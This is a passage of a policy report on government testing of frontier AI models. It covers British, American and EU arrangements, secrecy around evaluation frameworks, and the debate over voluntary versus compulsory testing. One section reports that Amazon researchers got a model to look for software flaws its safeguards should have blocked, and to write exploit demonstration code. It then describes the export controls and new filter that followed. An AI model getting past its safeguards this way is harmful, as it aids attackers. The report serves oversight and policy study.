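The companies' involvement is a little unclear. Axios reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that those companies and Meta hadn't seen details before the August meeting. Both can be true if the companies had seen only an early version. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way, so the new process may change less than the secrecy suggests.

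### Voluntary access in Britain and legal powers in the EU

UK AISI can't force a company to hand over an unreleased model. It says its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers make their systems more secure. Companies have a reason to take part because they get free help from specialists who are good at breaking their defences. A company could still withdraw if it expected a damaging result.

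The European Commission depends less on developers' goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if it can't tell from a developer's documents whether the developer is following the rules, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can request access to a model through the developer's usual interface or by other technical means, including source code.

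The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

There is no clear public record of the Commission using these powers to evaluate a model or fine a developer. The powers may still encourage companies to cooperate, because refusing could lead to a fine. It is too early to tell how the Commission would handle a dispute, such as one over whether "other technical means" includes a version of the model without safeguards.

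AISI's voluntary access may be better in some ways than the EU's legal powers. The EU's powers apply mainly to models that developers offer on the European market, whereas AISI can see a model weeks before anyone else outside the company uses it. A legal demand may get testers a working copy of the model but not help from the engineers who know how to use it. But the EU can investigate developers that don't want their models tested.

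### What the American centre has published since June 2026

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the president's order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report and describes a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

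During the pause, CAISI still published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. Both models are Chinese, so CAISI may have had no partner's secrets to protect. But if it publishes only its assessments of Chinese models, the public gets a distorted picture even when every report is accurate. Readers will learn, for example, that Chinese models lack adequate safeguards, but not whether CAISI found similar problems in American models.

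Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The framework for the new cyber tests was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The DualChem chemistry test came out in October, after the centre had become CAISSI, but FedScoop reports that Scale AI, rather than the government, published it.

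The dispute over the centre's independence also grew in October. CNA, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

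That reason is plausible, because if testers find that a model is dangerous a week before its release, a report that passes slowly through several departments may arrive too late. But the officials who want quick access to the findings also want American companies to lead the world in AI, so they may not welcome bad news about an American model.

In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described the new reporting arrangement similarly. The centre still had no permanent director. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which calls for secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

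### The case for secrecy and the objections to it

Keeping the tests themselves secret is easy to defend. Developers might train on published hacking tasks, and hostile states could use them to work out which attacks American agencies know how to detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes much of the order but accepts the point about hostile states. Companies may also share more if they trust the government not to reveal their designs or embarrass them before a launch.

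These reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the voluntary framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality and early access. Publishing rules on who may see a model, for how long and under what protections wouldn't help anyone cheat on a hacking test. As the White House official told Axios, the government needn't broadcast something to everyone just because it is unclassified, but that isn't a reason to withhold rules that companies may want to follow.

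Because of the secrecy, companies outside the August meeting might have to decide whether to join a process without knowing its terms or whether it covers their models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders can't see which companies are covered, what the criteria are or who gets early access. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies will know the details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics fear this will give the companies inside the process a head start.

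Secrecy also makes oversight difficult. Hickok points out that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Journalists couldn't get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Some developers might not learn how their own models performed, because their staff lack security clearances, and would then struggle to fix any weaknesses the government found.

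The government could reduce these problems without publishing its test questions. Each year it could report how many models it tested, how long each test lasted, how many models crossed the threshold and how often a developer made changes as a result. If the names of the models were too sensitive to publish, a congressional committee with security clearances could check them. Outsiders would still be unable to judge any particular result, but they could see whether the government was testing most of the important models and whether anyone acted on the findings.

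### What government findings have changed

The clearest effects of government testing so far are security fixes. NIST credits CAISI's work with AISI for security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic, including the fixes to ChatGPT Agent. These cases show that government testing can be useful, but they are also the ones that the agencies and companies have most reason to publicise. If a company had disputed a finding or released a model without fixing the problem, the public might not have heard about it.

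Governments have also restricted access to models, although no known case began with a government test. In the best-documented case, the US government issued an export control order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a warning from Amazon. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for, and in one instance it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order, issued on 12 June, three days after the models' release, barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

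Anthropic then repeated the tests on other models. It reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. On that evidence, this gap added almost no risk beyond that posed by other models. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and it hasn't ruled out that Amazon's method could have unlocked more dangerous help with further work.

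Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company says the government's researchers at CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If this is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that were in place when it restricted the models. The episode would probably have been shorter, or might not have happened, if officials had asked for that comparison first.

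On 26 June the government let an approved group use Mythos 5. The group numbered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Its letter cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks, coordinate the release of future models and disclose malicious use, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

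The case also led Anthropic to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for measuring how serious a gap in a model's safeguards is. The scale would rate each gap on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. A common scale could help governments avoid treating every gap as an emergency, but they should check the scores themselves, because the companies proposing it also sell the models.

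OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day that Mythos 5 returned to some users. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities before the launch, and the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each of about 20 partners by name, whereas OpenAI says only that it had told the government they were taking part.

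This was a government decision about a release, but neither account cites a test result as the reason for it. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical. The company agreed to the request because it thought this was the quickest way to a wider release, which it planned for the following weeks. It objected to making the practice permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. Defenders would lose less if the government chose the partners well, but 20 organisations are a tiny share of those that need protecting.

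With GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI acted on its own assessment. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and at first it limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. AISI's result on Zero Energy came three months after the release, so it couldn't have caused the delay, though it may affect how OpenAI handles later models.

There seems to be no public case in which a government test alone stopped or delayed a frontier model's release. The tests may have had more effect than this suggests, since a developer that gets a worrying result in private could add a safeguard or postpone the launch without saying why. The main public evidence for the value of government testing is therefore repaired flaws, and outsiders can't tell how often a serious finding changed nothing.

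### Voluntary or compulsory testing

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it is faster and more flexible, because officials can change a test when models improve without waiting for a legislature to amend the law. Companies that volunteer may also offer more help than a law could require, such as the engineers and computing power that Anthropic has promised. Compulsory testing also needs enough staff. A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director might delay releases if every company had to wait for it to finish testing.

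The main weakness of a voluntary scheme is that a developer can refuse to join. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the possible gaps in the June order, along with criteria that cover too few models and reviews that are too short to find the risks. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance of all five joining would be only 33%. In practice, refusals wouldn't be random, because a developer that has spent little on safeguards has the most to fear from a test.

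Competition can make this worse. If testing delays a launch by a month, a company that volunteers may lose customers to one that doesn't. Sacks replies that a 30-day review needn't delay a launch because companies can do it alongside their other preparations. But if he is right, the same is true of a compulsory 30-day review, which removes one of the main objections to making review compulsory.

Another objection is that governments could use compulsory testing to punish companies they dislike. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute raised this fear even about the government's role in choosing trusted partners under the voluntary order. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a serious concern, but keeping the tests voluntary doesn't remove the danger. The government used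 export controls to shut off Fable 5 without any law on AI testing, and Anthropic now cooperates knowing that the controls could return. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal might protect a company better than an informal arrangement with officials who can turn off its main product.

Anthropic wants the rules written into "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. Its experience in June gives it good reason to want predictable rules. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a law should probably cover only the few developers whose models are near the frontier. A bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluations of certain models before release, but Congress hasn't decided whether to move beyond the voluntary approach.

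Much of the disagreement is over whether a developer must wait for permission to release a model, not whether a government may examine it. A law could require 30 days of access before release without requiring approval. Governments would learn what a new model can do even if its developer didn't want them to, and an understaffed testing centre couldn't hold up the release. But a government that found something alarming on the last day would need a separate power to stop the release, or would have to persuade the developer to wait.

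This seems the best starting point for American developers, but it would do little about foreign developers that release open-weight models. Moonshot AI had no duty to show Kimi K3 to the American or British government first. They could assess it before the planned release of its parameters only because Moonshot had already put a hosted version online.
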